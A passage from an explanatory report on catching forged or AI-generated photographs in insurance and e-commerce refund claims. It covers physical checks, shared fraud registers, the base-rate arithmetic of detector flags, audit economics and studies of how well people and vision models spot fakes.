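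A packing video can show that the buyer photographed a different fruit from the one shipped, but it can't show that the shipped fruit arrived fresh. A merchant who films every shipment told Zhang and colleagues that platforms reject a buyer's claim only when the evidence against it is very strong.

Merchants see only a customer's purchases and returns in their own shop. Platforms see the customer's whole account history and can notice when several accounts share an address. One platform worker warned that staff may give this history too much weight and neglect the evidence in the current case.

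### Returning the goods

A merchant can check whether a mug is broken by having the buyer return it. But the buyer has to pack and send it and wait several days longer for the refund, and the merchant often pays for postage, handling and inspection. If these cost $8 for a $20 mug and two in every 100 claims are false, requiring returns for all 100 costs $800 and prevents at most $40 in false refunds. The rule could save more by deterring false claims, but it would also put off some honest customers. Practical Ecommerce gives a similar example of a policy that costs $100,000 and prevents $30,000 of fraud.

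A return can create a second loss for the merchant. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that if a buyer has used an item and returns it as faulty, the merchant can't resell it and loses the cost of shipping both ways. A return protects the merchant only if the refund is held until someone has opened the parcel.

### Sending an engineer

An engineer who examines the car can expose any picture that adds a dent to an intact door, however good the forgery. The inspection can also reveal some staged or old damage. Rust inside a supposedly fresh scratch, or a dent at the wrong height for the post the driver reported hitting, would contradict the driver's account. A clean dent is harder to date, and one made carefully with a hammer may show no sign of staging.

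Inspections take much more time than database searches. An engineer who sees six cars a day needs 167 working days for 1,000 claims. The insurer pays for the inspections, and the driver has to make the car available and put off the repair.

Inspecting every small claim would worsen delays, which are already a common source of complaints. According to Insurance Business' *Silos, surging complaints and deepfake fraud*, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority received a record 111,373 complaints in 2025, of which about 36,000 concerned general insurance. Claim delays were the leading issue across all financial services, though the figures don't separate out delays caused by fraud checks.

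Even a physical examination can miss fraud when the examiner has no access to other companies' records. Verisk's *The future of insurance fraud detection* describes a woman who repeatedly froze a dead cat, insured it with a new company, defrosted it, took it to another vet and filed a claim. She collected thousands before a vet noticed that the cat was decomposing and called a fraud tip line. Each vet saw a real dead cat, but shared records could have revealed the earlier claims.

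### Codes and seals

A shop can attach a unique code to each parcel or product, record it with the order and require it to appear in any photograph of damage. Some platforms already rely on anti-counterfeiting codes that merchants can scan. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding random patterns or shipment-specific QR codes to packaging, which they expect would be hard to imitate without knowing the marker in advance.

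A code in the photograph stops a buyer from using someone else's picture or sending the same one to several shops. It does little against an edit to part of the image, because the buyer has the parcel and can photograph the real code beside an intact mug, then add a crack. Image models that accept reference pictures may also be able to copy the code into a generated scene.

Codes are more useful when the buyer returns the goods. A seal that breaks when removed can show that the buyer sent back a counterfeit. The merchant pays for the label and for staff to scan it, which takes seconds, and the buyer has to keep the seal intact. This works poorly for fresh fruit, because a label on the skin is not evidence about the flesh.

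### Sharing records between insurers

Investigators caught the Idaho driver described earlier by matching claims he had made to two different insurers. A single insurer can't do this from its own files, so insurers in several countries share records.

The Insurance Council of Australia announced a national platform for insurers to share fraud patterns and investigate together, starting with car claims, in *ICA, EXL and Shift launch new collaboration to build insurance fraud detection* (2025). The council planned to start building it in early 2026 with the technology companies Shift Technology and EXL. The platform is meant to alert investigators to suspicious activity in real time, before an insurer pays.

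Andrew Gill, who runs the council's counter-fraud division, told an industry meeting in Sydney in May 2026 that organised criminals were "very organised but not particularly sophisticated", according to Wood. They submit claims with the same vehicles and damage photographs to several insurers, hoping that the insurers don't compare files. By combining records, insurers found a claimant whose house had supposedly been struck by lightning 41 times. Gill said insurers had identified tens of millions of dollars in fraud by cooperating, and that the system was expanding from motor into pet, travel and home contents insurance.

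These totals don't show how much of the fraud involved false images, and the wider Australian figures are hard to compare. *AI fraud arms race forces insurers and brokers on to the front* (Wood, 2026) gives A$560 million of detected opportunistic fraud in motor and property insurance for 2023. The later article puts detected motor, home and contents fraud at about A$250 million in the previous year, plus A$50 million from joint work. The gap may reflect different definitions, so it isn't good evidence that fraud fell. In October 2026, insurers were still saying that their defences had not kept pace with doctored photographs, according to *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (Insurance Business, 2026).

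British insurers share several systems. According to MIB's *Insurance Fraud Bureau*, MIB is legally responsible for the data in one of them, the Claims and Underwriting Exchange. Verisk's *Connecting the dots* describes a newer platform through which insurers and investigators exchange intelligence. Large insurers can also use AI to search their own customer records, and Hughes (2026), in *Avengers Assemble*, asks whether this is making the shared fraud database obsolete. Searching only their own records would be a poor substitute when a claimant moves to a new insurer after each claim.

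### Privacy limits on shared records

Gill argues that Australia's Privacy Act allows insurers to exchange information and provides a framework for doing so. Other countries' systems show what such a framework can include.

The Hong Kong Federation of Insurers' *Insurance Fraud Prevention Claims Database* lists the data that insurers submit for each new claim, including policy numbers, dates, identity documents and the names of clinics and repair shops. The database keeps entries for at most seven years, and customers can see and correct their own data. Outside auditors check the system, and most members of its steering committee come from outside the industry. The list doesn't mention photographs, so a database of this kind could reveal that someone had claimed twice for the same accident, but not that the same photograph had been used in unrelated claims.

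In New Zealand, customers can object to having their claims in the shared register, but ICNZ, the insurers' association, says insurers may then decline to insure them.

Britain's Insurance Fraud Register carries more serious consequences because it lists people whom insurers have judged to be fraudsters. According to the register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?*, an insurer must be able to show dishonesty on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). There must also be an outcome, such as a refused claim or a cancelled policy, and the insurer must notify the person. No conviction is needed. An entry lasts five years and can make insurance, loans and mortgages harder to get. The register's rules describe it as part of an investigation, not an automated decision tool, although each insurer decides how to use the information.

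Shops and marketplaces share less information. Ten of the 29 people Zhang and colleagues interviewed thought privacy rules hindered fraud databases covering several platforms. The researchers suggest that platforms exchange fingerprints of the evidence instead of customers' personal data. A platform could send a 64-bit perceptual hash of each refund photograph to a shared index and learn only whether another platform had received a similar image.

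Pooling would also multiply false matches. If ten insurers combined archives of a million photographs each, the best system in Morra and Lamberti's study would return about 14 false matches for every new picture, instead of the one or two it would return for a single insurer. Staff might then have to open other insurers' customer files to rule out these matches. A shared index would therefore need a stricter threshold than one insurer's own search, which would make it miss more repeat photographs taken from a new angle.

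## What a detector's score is worth when most claims are honest

Detectors raise many false alarms when most claims are honest, so the right response to a flagged claim depends on how common fraudulent claims are.

### Ten thousand claims

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims with one photograph each, and 2% of the photographs are false. The 2% is assumed, because nobody has measured the real share. The detector has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1.57%, which Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini-3.8-Flash on circulating fakes. For simplicity, every claim with a genuine photograph counts as honest, so the example ignores staged damage.

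| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 154 | 9,646 | 9,800 |
| Total | 274 | 9,726 | 10,000 |

Of the 274 flagged claims, 120 are forged, so the detector's precision is 44%. If the insurer refused every flagged claim, it would stop 120 forgers but also turn away 154 honest people.

For a base rate *π*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the chance *p* that a flagged claim is false is

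*p = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)*

At a base rate of 0.5%, the detector catches 30 of 50 false claims and flags 156 honest ones, so precision falls to 16%. A flag is still strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a claim is false by *r/f*, or about 38. But the odds before a flag are only 1 to 49 when the base rate is 2%, and 1 to 199 when it is 0.5%.

Reducing false alarms would improve precision more than raising recall would. In the 2% example, perfect recall would raise precision from 44% to 57%, while halving the false positive rate and leaving recall at 60% would raise it to 61%.

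The false positive rate is also uncertain. The 1.57% comes from ten errors on 638 photographs, so the true rate for similar pictures could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.9%. Precision would be about 60% at the low end of that range and about 30% at the high end. The false positive rate for claims photographs could fall outside the range, because most of the 638 came from news sites.

### Claims with several photographs

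A car claim often includes several photographs, and the insurer might flag the claim if the detector flags any of them. If a claim has six genuine photographs and the detector's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9843⁶, or about 9%. That is roughly 890 of the 9,800 honest claimants.

A forger may need to fake only the close-up. False alarms on the other five pictures, which are genuine, raise the chance of flagging the false claim only from 60% to 63%. Precision drops to about 12%.

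The detector's errors on photographs of the same car are probably not independent, because the pictures come from one phone and go through one upload page. If it always made the same mistake on all six pictures, it would flag only 1.57% of honest claims. The real figure should lie between 1.57% and 9%, the rate if the errors were independent. An insurer can measure it by running the detector on whole claims that a repairer has confirmed, and can then set a threshold for the highest score in a claim instead of using one designed for single pictures.

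### When a referral is worth its cost

A flag that is wrong more than half the time can still justify a referral. Let *V* be the payout, *s* the chance that a reviewer proves a false claim to be false, *c* the cost of the review, and *d* the harm that the delay does to an honest claimant. Reviewing a claim saves *p · s · V* on average. It always costs *c*, and it costs a further *d* if the claimant is honest, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. The insurer should therefore refer the claim when

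*p · s · V > c + (1 − p) · d*

Assume that *s* is 0.8, *c* is $30 and *d* is $10. For a flagged claim in the 2% example, *p* is 0.438, and the break-even payout is (30 + 0.562 × 10) / (0.438 × 0.8), or about $102. The same calculation gives very different limits for other claims:

| Claim | Chance that it is false | Break-even payout |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, base rate 2% | 43.8% | $102 |
| Flagged, base rate 0.5% | 16.1% | $298 |
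| Flagged, base rate 2%, six photographs with one false | 12.4% | $390 |
| No detector, base rate 2% | 2.0% | $2,490 |
| Passed by the detector, base rate 2% | 0.8% | $6,070 |

Suppose every claim in the example is for $600, the amount owed to the driver with the scraped door. Reviewing the 274 flagged claims would save $57,600 and cost $9,760, including the cost of delays. Reviewing all 10,000 would save $96,000 but cost $398,000. The detector is useful here for choosing which claims a person should review, even though it is too inaccurate to justify refusing any of them.

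The rule also explains why platforms pay small claims without review. Even if a review cost only $1 and a delay did only $1 of harm, reviewing a flagged refund would break even at a payout of about $4.50. The near-automatic approval that platform staff described covers refunds under $3, which is below that break-even point.

Which claims the rule sends to review depends on whose losses it includes. When a merchant bears the cost of a refund, a platform that considers only its own losses sets *V* near zero and has little reason to review even large claims. An insurer that ignores the harm of delay sets *d* to zero and refers too many honest people. The rule also assumes that reviewers never refuse an honest claim. If they sometimes do, the rule understates the harm of referral.

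### How forgers respond to a fixed rule

The break-even payout is correct only while forgers ignore it. If an insurer pays every claim under $102 without review, a forger can learn the limit by noticing which claims go through at once, and then claim $95 repeatedly.

Suppose 2,000 claims fall below the limit and 40 of them are false. If forgers then submit 200 more small false claims, the share that are false rises from 2% to 11%. A flag on a small claim would be correct 82% of the time, and the break-even payout would fall to about $48. If the insurer lowered its limit to $48, forgers could submit claims below that too.

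Forgers can also try again. If each attempt has a 40% chance of passing the detector and the attempts are independent, at least one of three passes 78% of the time. The chance would be lower if three versions of the same dent get similar scores, as they may, but a forger who sees each result can learn what to change.

The insurer can respond by keeping the highest score from every upload. A forger who uploads three false pictures would then need all three to pass, which has a 6% chance. But an honest customer who retakes a blurry photograph would also be flagged more often, with the chance rising from 1.6% for one upload to 4.6% for three. The method also fails if the forger opens a new account for each attempt.

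Some forgers will always find a way to avoid a warning sign. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, worked out when such a sign is still useful. If a share *m* of forgers can switch it off, it still points towards fraud as long as

*(1 − m) · r > f*

For the detector in the example, this holds until about 97% of forgers can evade it, but precision falls much sooner. If half of forgers can evade it, the detector catches 60 false claims instead of 120, and precision drops from 44% to 28%.

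### Townsend's model of costly checks

Since at least the 1970s, economists have studied how to pay claims when checking them costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, analysed an agreement between two people, one of whom faces an uncertain loss. Only that person knows the size of the loss unless someone pays to verify it. The two agree in advance which losses to verify and how much money will change hands. Townsend assumed that verification always reveals the truth, that both people know how likely each loss is, and that the person at risk dislikes uncertainty.

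If an insurer paid $200 for a small unverified loss and $600 for a large one, everyone with an unverified loss would report the large one. The insurer must therefore pay the same amount for every unverified loss, and can vary the payment with the loss only when someone checks it. Townsend showed that the best agreement of this kind has a threshold, which is the deductible in an ordinary insurance policy. People bear losses below it themselves, and the insurer verifies every loss above it and pays.

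In these terms, a photograph that anyone can fake in seconds is closer to a customer's statement than to verification. In Townsend's model, an insurer that paid more for pictures of larger dents, with no other check, would soon receive only pictures of large dents. Real insurers can pay on photographs because many customers wouldn't cheat even if they could get away with it, which the model leaves out.

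### Scoring and auditing insurance claims

Dionne and colleagues modeled honesty by giving each policyholder a private moral cost of fraud, which is low for opportunists and high for scrupulous people. In their model, anyone can file a claim for an accident that never happened. If an investigation exposes the fraud, the policyholder gets nothing and pays a fine. Policyholders know how likely the insurer is to investigate a false claim, and they cheat if the expected gain exceeds their moral cost.

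The insurer sees red flags, such as a late report or reluctance to hand over original documents. It ranks combinations of flags by how much more often they occur in false claims than in honest ones. Under the best strategy, it investigates every claim above a certain rank and pays the rest. This fixed rule looks like a random check to claimants who can't control or predict their flags.

The researchers fitted the model to theft and collision claims from a large European insurer, using 13 flags, which form 8,192 combinations. The average claim cost €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. If deterrence is ignored, the best policy was to investigate 9.23% of claims. These would include 67% of the fraudulent claims and 4% of the honest ones, so 57.8% of investigations would find fraud. On 500,000 claims, the policy would save about €21 million, or 41%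 of the cost of fraud.

This version of the model is a special case of the referral rule above. If investigators always find the truth and delay does no harm, the rule reduces to *p > c/V*, a threshold of 280/1,284, or 22%. The base-rate arithmetic also applies here. If only 2% of the insurer's claims had been fraudulent, 24% of the flags would have been correct instead of 57.8%.

The 22% cut-off changes once deterrence counts. An investigation that costs more than it recovers can still be worthwhile if the prospect of it discourages other people from cheating. With *D* as the value of the fraud that one more check prevents elsewhere, the referral rule becomes

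*p · s · V + D > c + (1 − p) · d*

Reviewing a flagged $60 claim in the earlier example recovers $21 on average and costs almost $36, so it is worthwhile if it deters more than about $15 of other fraud. Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre, because the unit would then drop the checks that lose money but deter fraud.

The insurer also has to keep its promise to check. If checks deter nearly everyone, they will find almost no fraud, and managers will be tempted to stop them. *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (Picard, 1996) found that the market outcome depends on whether insurers can credibly commit to auditing claims. An insurer without that commitment might check claims only when a check pays for itself. With a $600 payout, a $30 review and an 80% chance of proving fraud when it is present, fraud could then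 rise to about 6% of claims before checking became worthwhile.

### The case for random checks

Townsend also showed that a fixed rule can waste money. In an example with two possible outcomes, a person who lied under the fixed rule would certainly be caught and left with nothing. This is a stronger deterrent than necessary, so the insurer can save money by verifying slightly less often without making lying attractive.

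A similar calculation gives the lowest audit rate that deters a forger. Suppose a forger who cares only about money spends *g* on a fake and hopes to receive *V*. With probability *q*, the insurer checks the claim and discovers the fake, and the forger gets nothing and pays a penalty *B*. The expected gain is *V − g − q(V + B)*, which is zero or less when

*q ≥ (V − g) / (V + B)*

Deterring a false $600 claim that carries a $2,400 penalty takes a 20% chance of detection if the fake costs nothing to make. If staging the damage cost the forger $200, about 13% would be enough. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, distinguishes models in which insurers pay to verify claims from models in which policyholders spend resources to avoid detection. Image models have reduced what policyholders need to spend, so insurers need to check more often to deter the same people.

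Small claims need fewer checks if the penalty stays the same. For a $95 claim, the required chance of detection is 3.8%. If reviewers prove fraud in 80% of the false claims they check, the insurer has to check 4.8% of claims at random. At $30 a review plus the harm of delay, this costs about $1.90 per claim received, roughly what the insurer loses to fraud at a 2% base rate. If forgers keep their claims below the limit and the base rate there reaches 11%, fraud costs more than $10 per claim received, and random checks are clearly worth their cost.

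This calculation depends on the penalty. If the only consequence is losing an account that the forger can replace for free, *B* is close to zero and only near-certain detection deters forgery. Random checks therefore work better for an insurer that knows its policyholders than for a shop that lets anyone register with a new email address.

*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies who should face these checks. In its model, an agency uses a published score to decide who receives a benefit, people report some of the information themselves, and the agency can audit only a limited number of them. When everyone above a fixed score receives the benefit, the best policy is to give everyone who could have gained by lying the same chance of being audited. If the agency audited some lies less often, people would switch to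 those. The benefit in the model has the same value for everyone, but a false insurance claim for $600 is more tempting than one for $95, so claims for $600 need a higher audit rate.

*Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) finds that when a decision-maker can audit only some of the people who want a share of a resource, the best system combines random audits with a cut-off on what people report. Insurers could also pay slightly less for unchecked claims. In Fagart and Picard's *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (1999), people whose claims go unverified bear an extra deductible, under certain assumptions about their attitude to risk. Paying less in this way would reduce the gain from a forgery but also cost honest customers money.

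More audits aren't always better, because audits sometimes wrongly flag honest people. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models this problem. In its simplest case, where all the potential cheats are alike, welfare peaks at the audit rate that just deters them. Auditing beyond that rate only harms honest people, since nobody is left to deter. When people differ in how much they would lose if caught, the best uniform rate deters those with the most to lose while some of the others still cheat, so some remaining fraud is not a sign that the audits have failed.

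In the same model, a $600 forgery is equally unattractive with a 20% chance of detection and a $2,400 penalty, or a 50% chance and a $600 penalty. A company that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, because checks cost it money, while a planner who counts that harm prefers more checks and lighter penalties. This is an argument against insurers relying on the threat of a fraud-register entry to make up for rare or careless checks.

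A practical policy could be to refer flagged claims above the break-even payout and a random share of all other claims, including small ones and those the detector passed. A forger who finds the limit, or whose picture passes the detector, would still face some risk of referral.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The referral rule requires *p*, the chance that a claim is false, but a detector returns a score. If the score is calibrated, it equals that chance, so 90% of claims that score 0.9 are false. Few detectors are calibrated for claims, partly because developers often train them on roughly equal numbers of genuine and false pictures, whereas most claims are honest.

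If a detector is calibrated on such a balanced collection, an insurer can convert its score *u* with

*p / (1 − p) = u / (1 − u) × π / (1 − π)*

If 2% of claims are false, a score of 0.9 gives odds of 9 × 2/98, or about 0.18, so the claim has about a 16% chance of being false. A score of 0.99 gives about 67%. A claims handler who read 0.9 as a 90% chance of fraud would greatly overestimate the risk.

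The formula corrects only the base rate. It assumes that the detector tells fake claims photographs from real ones as well as it did with its training pictures, which is doubtful. In the test by Yu and colleagues, each of the ten visual detectors had an AUC 7 to 45 points lower on circulating fakes than its average on other benchmarks. A lower AUC means that the detector is worse at ranking fakes above real images, and no conversion of the scores can correct that.

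A more reliable method is to group the insurer's own claims by score, investigate a random sample from each group, and use the share found to be false as *p*. Each group should cover a wide range of scores, because a share based on only a few investigated claims is a rough estimate.

### Monitoring when the true answer is rarely known

Most paid claims never receive a check that would reveal a forgery. *Strategies for detecting fraudulent claims in the automobile insurance industry* (Viaene, Ayuso and colleagues, 2007) reports that claim-screening systems draw on records of previously investigated claims. Those are mostly claims that looked suspicious. A system trained only on them gets better at finding familiar frauds but receives no information about the frauds it misses.

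Dionne and colleagues needed honest claims to compare with the 673 that the insurer's investigators had classed as established or suspected fraud. They drew about 1,000 at random from the claims the insurer had not suspected, and left out 55 that contained some indication of fraud. In the final sample, 37% of the claims were fraudulent, far above the estimated 8% among all the insurer's claims, so they resampled the data to match that estimate before calculating the best policy.

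The random audit of paid claims described earlier can also be used to estimate how many false claims a detector misses. Suppose the insurer investigates all 274 flagged claims in the example and finds 120 false ones, then investigates a random 500 of the other 9,726 and finds four. It would estimate that about 78 false claims had passed and that recall was 61%. With only four cases, recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 85%. A sample of 2,000 with 16 false claims would narrow this to between about 49% and 73%.

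The random sample also shows whether fraud is falling or the detector is getting worse. In both rows of this table, the detector flags about 52 false claims and 155 honest ones:

| What changed | False claims in 10,000 | Recall | False claims that pass | Expected in a random 2,000 of the passed claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgers adopted a new image model | 200 | 26% | 148 | 30 |
| Fewer people submitted false images | 87 | 60% | 35 | 7 |

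Without the sample, a manager would see precision fall from 44% to 25% in both cases and might wrongly conclude that fraud had fallen.

The best audit rate also takes time to learn. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti studied a company that sees only its net results from auditing. With a single kind of check and certain difficult mixtures of cheats, the total loss from not knowing the best rate in advance grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of claims. With eight times as many claims, the total loss would be four times as large, so the loss per claim would halve. The result assumes the mixture of cheats stays the same, which new image models make unlikely.

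Aboutajdine and Picard, in *Should I Stalk or Should I Go?*, model an auditor who deals with the same service providers repeatedly and learns from each audit which ones are honest. An insurer might therefore inspect several early claims from a new repair shop, even if each inspection costs more than it is likely to recover, because the results will affect how it treats the shop's later claims.

The sampled claims need a check that doesn't rely on the photograph, since a reviewer may accept the same fake that the detector passed. A repairer who sees the car provides one at little extra cost. When the insurer pays cash instead, the car may go unexamined, and a forger whose car is intact has good reason to ask for cash. The insurer should therefore sample cash settlements more heavily and adjust for this when it estimates the total.

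## What human reviewers can and cannot judge

Human review can mean looking at a photograph to judge whether it is genuine, or investigating the claim by questioning the claimant, checking records or sending someone to see the car. In most studies, people judge photographs poorly. There is less evidence on how well investigation works, and it comes largely from interviews and individual cases.

### Judging claims photographs by eye

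In the experiment closest to claims work, Tan and colleagues showed people the same pictures of everyday disputes that they gave to AI models. Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged 20 pictures, half of them generated, and could answer "real", "synthetic" or "unsure". Excluding "unsure" answers, they were right 64.8% of the time. They mistook 34.6% of the fakes for real and 35.8% of the genuine photographs for synthetic.

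Their success depended heavily on the image model. They caught 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 51% of those from Flux-2-Max and 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, which is no better than tossing a coin. The type of picture mattered too:

| Type of picture | Genuine pictures rejected | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts and lists | 51.3% | 29.1% |
| Car damage | 38.0% | 27.8% |
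| Spoiled food | 37.0% | 39.0% |
| Clothing defects | 32.5% | 38.3% |
| Damaged electronics | 31.2% | 43.1% |

People who rejected genuine receipts often pointed to creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Telling staff to watch for odd-looking receipts may therefore lead them to reject more honest expense claims.

A layperson's verdict of "fake" is weak evidence. It multiplies the odds that a picture is false by 0.654/0.358, or about 1.8, while a flag from the detector in the 10,000-claim example multiplies them by about 38. That detector flagged 120 forgeries and 154 honest claims. If lay reviewers then judged the flagged pictures by eye, with errors independent of the detector's, they would refuse about 78 of the forgeries and 55 of the honest claims, and release the other 42 forgeries for payment.

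Claims staff have some advantages over the participants, who could not zoom in or see a claim file. But the participants knew that some pictures were fake, and none of the fakes were locally edited photos.

### Where the "50%" figure comes from

People are often said to recognise fake damage photographs only half the time. The figure comes from *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consultancy Milliman. According to its published summary, even experienced professionals did no better than chance.

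The figure appears to come from a short quiz that Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, described in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Participants judged which of 20 images of car damage, such as flat tyres, hail dents and broken mirrors, were real. The average score was 46%, with no significant difference by age or by experience with AI and fraud detection.

Neither the summary nor the interview gives the number of participants, how many of them handled claims professionally, or how many of the images were false. If 20 people took the quiz, they gave 400 answers, and a score of 46% could be the result of guessing. If 1,000 people took it, 46% would be clearly below chance, which would mean that the pictures misled them. If only a few professionals took part, the quiz could also have failed to detect a real advantage among them.

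The quiz result is plausible because it resembles what Tan and colleagues found for the strongest image models. But it is weak evidence about adjusters, and nobody appears to have published a larger test of adjusters on damage photographs.

### Radiologists and false X-rays

Radiologists provide the best evidence on whether expertise helps. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a study in which 17 radiologists from six countries, with 0 to 40 years of experience, examined 264 X-rays. Half were genuine, and either ChatGPT or RoentGen, an open model built for chest X-rays, had made the rest.

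The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) mentioned AI-generated images, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). With so few participants, the true share of radiologists who would notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 64%.

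Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were fake, they classified 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and muscles did better than the rest. The fakes tended to look too perfect, with very smooth bones and unusually clean fractures.

JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that radiologists' medical readings were about 92% accurate on both genuine and fake X-rays. They could correctly identify a fracture without noticing that the image was fake. Similarly, an adjuster can correctly estimate the cost of repairing a dent without noticing that the photo is fake, because adjusters are trained to price repairs, not to authenticate images.

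Some experts can barely distinguish real images from false ones. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two experienced neuroradiologists judged 150 brain scans, half of them synthetic. One labelled 17% of the synthetic scans and 20% of the real ones as fake, and the other labelled 20% of the synthetic scans and 16% of the real ones as fake. Both tended to call scans real whether or not they were. An adjuster who mostly handles honest claims could easily develop the same tendency.

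### Models that detect fakes better than people

People do much better on portraits, but the newest models have overtaken them. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults, who had each judged 20 pictures. The adults were right 85% of the time on average, ranging from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for people in their sixties. The best models released by June 2026 only matched the younger adults. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached a balanced accuracy of 92.8%.

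The researchers separated the ability to tell real from false from the tendency to favour one answer. They measured ability with

*d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)*

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The result is the gap, in standard deviations, between how suspicious fakes look and how suspicious genuine pictures look. It was about 2.4 for people in their twenties, 3.1 for GPT-5.6-sol and 3.4 for Claude Fable 5. The same formula gives only about 0.8 for the people who judged claims photographs in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The portraits came from image models available in July 2025, and each participant had practised on four pictures with feedback, so the 85% is a poor guide to claims work.

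At every age, people made about as many errors accepting fakes as rejecting genuine photographs, which made them more balanced than most of the models. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also rejected 22.7% of the genuine photographs, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted almost everything. When Kim and colleagues ran each model six times with different example pictures, about a quarter of its verdicts changed at least once, partly through random variation. An insurer that uses such a model needs to measure the model's bias on the insurer's own photographs and give it the same example pictures every time.

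### What warning, training and time change

The radiologists' results suggest that warning people helps them look for fakes, but a warning can also make them suspicious of genuine pictures. Half of the pictures were fake in the radiology study and in the experiments on portraits and claims photographs. A claims reviewer might see one fake in fifty files, and people may be less alert when fakes are that rare.

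Short training with examples moderately improves people's ability to tell AI images from real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), which included recaptured pictures and pictures that had passed through online platforms, people recognised 42.1% of AI images before seeing a few examples and 55.9% afterwards. Their accuracy on real images also rose, from 77.5% to 81.9%, so the improvement did not come simply from calling more images fake.

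Practice without feedback does little to improve people's ability to spot false pictures. The participants in the claims experiment were right 63.2% of the time on their first five pictures and 64.2% on their last five. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a test of 165 people on pictures chosen to be difficult. They averaged 54% and improved little when they repeated the test. Claims reviewers are in much the same position, because nobody tells them which approved pictures were false. The random audits described in the previous section could supply that feedback.

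Training on visible flaws also goes out of date. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of the people who judged at least ten pictures got nine or more of the first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing. But the fakes in that experiment came from earlier image models, and a reviewer who learned to look for misshapen hands or nonsense lettering would now pass many fakes that have neither. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that staff training urged vigilance but gave no practical guidance on recognising forgeries.

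In the claims experiment, the fastest fifth of answers took about 12 seconds each and were right 72.0% of the time, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were right 60.6% of the time. People probably spent longest on the hardest pictures, so the result does not show that taking longer harms judgment, but it does suggest that a reviewer who is still unsure after a minute should ask for other evidence.

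Equipment may make a small difference. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports that people who used computers scored higher than others. Participants chose their own devices, so the difference may come from who owns a computer rather than from the equipment itself, but giving reviewers large screens and the original files costs little.

### Working with a detector

Most companies that combine people and software show the reviewer the software's verdict and let the reviewer decide. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, on tasks including medical diagnosis, deepfake videos and online reviews. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

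People usually kept their first opinion. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they changed their answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they gave up their correct answer about 20% of the time, which is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In these data, ignoring good advice was the more common mistake. Advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the overall gain was about 3 points.

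Berger and colleagues recommend that a person and the AI each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.45 points overall, but 22% to 49% of cases needed the second person.

Whether the method would work for claims photographs depends on how good the people are. If errors are independent, each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the procedure is right with probability

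*h² + 2h(1 − h)a*

Under the formula, the answer is correct if both people would be right, or if one of them would be and the AI agrees with that person. Suppose the AI is 79% accurate, which was Gemini-3-Flash's balanced accuracy on claims photographs. With two people who are right 80% of the time, the procedure reaches 89%. With people who are right 65% of the time, like the participants in the claims experiment, it reaches 78%, slightly worse than the AI alone. With people who guess, it falls to 65%. The procedure improves on this AI only if the people are right at least 66% of the time.

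Human judges and models make different mistakes, so combining them well could help. In the claims experiment, the majority of human judges was right and the majority of models wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both majorities were wrong on 15.2%. A reviewer who always knew which side to believe would therefore have been right on about 85% of the images, but a reviewer cannot tell from the images which side is right.

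In the same experiment, people's accuracy rose from about 30% when they reported very low confidence to 82% when they reported the highest. The models' stated confidence, as described earlier, did not reliably indicate their accuracy. A review form should therefore let staff record how sure they are and send uncertain cases for further checks, instead of forcing them to answer yes or no.

Written explanations from the software are less helpful than they appear. When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its reasons were stock phrases, such as that the textures looked natural, whether or not the verdict was correct. Kim and colleagues also found that the cues models mentioned matched the models' verdicts rather than the truth about the image. A reviewer who reads such a reason learns only what the model decided. In the skin-cancer data that Berger and colleagues analysed, dermatologists who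 saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the advice.

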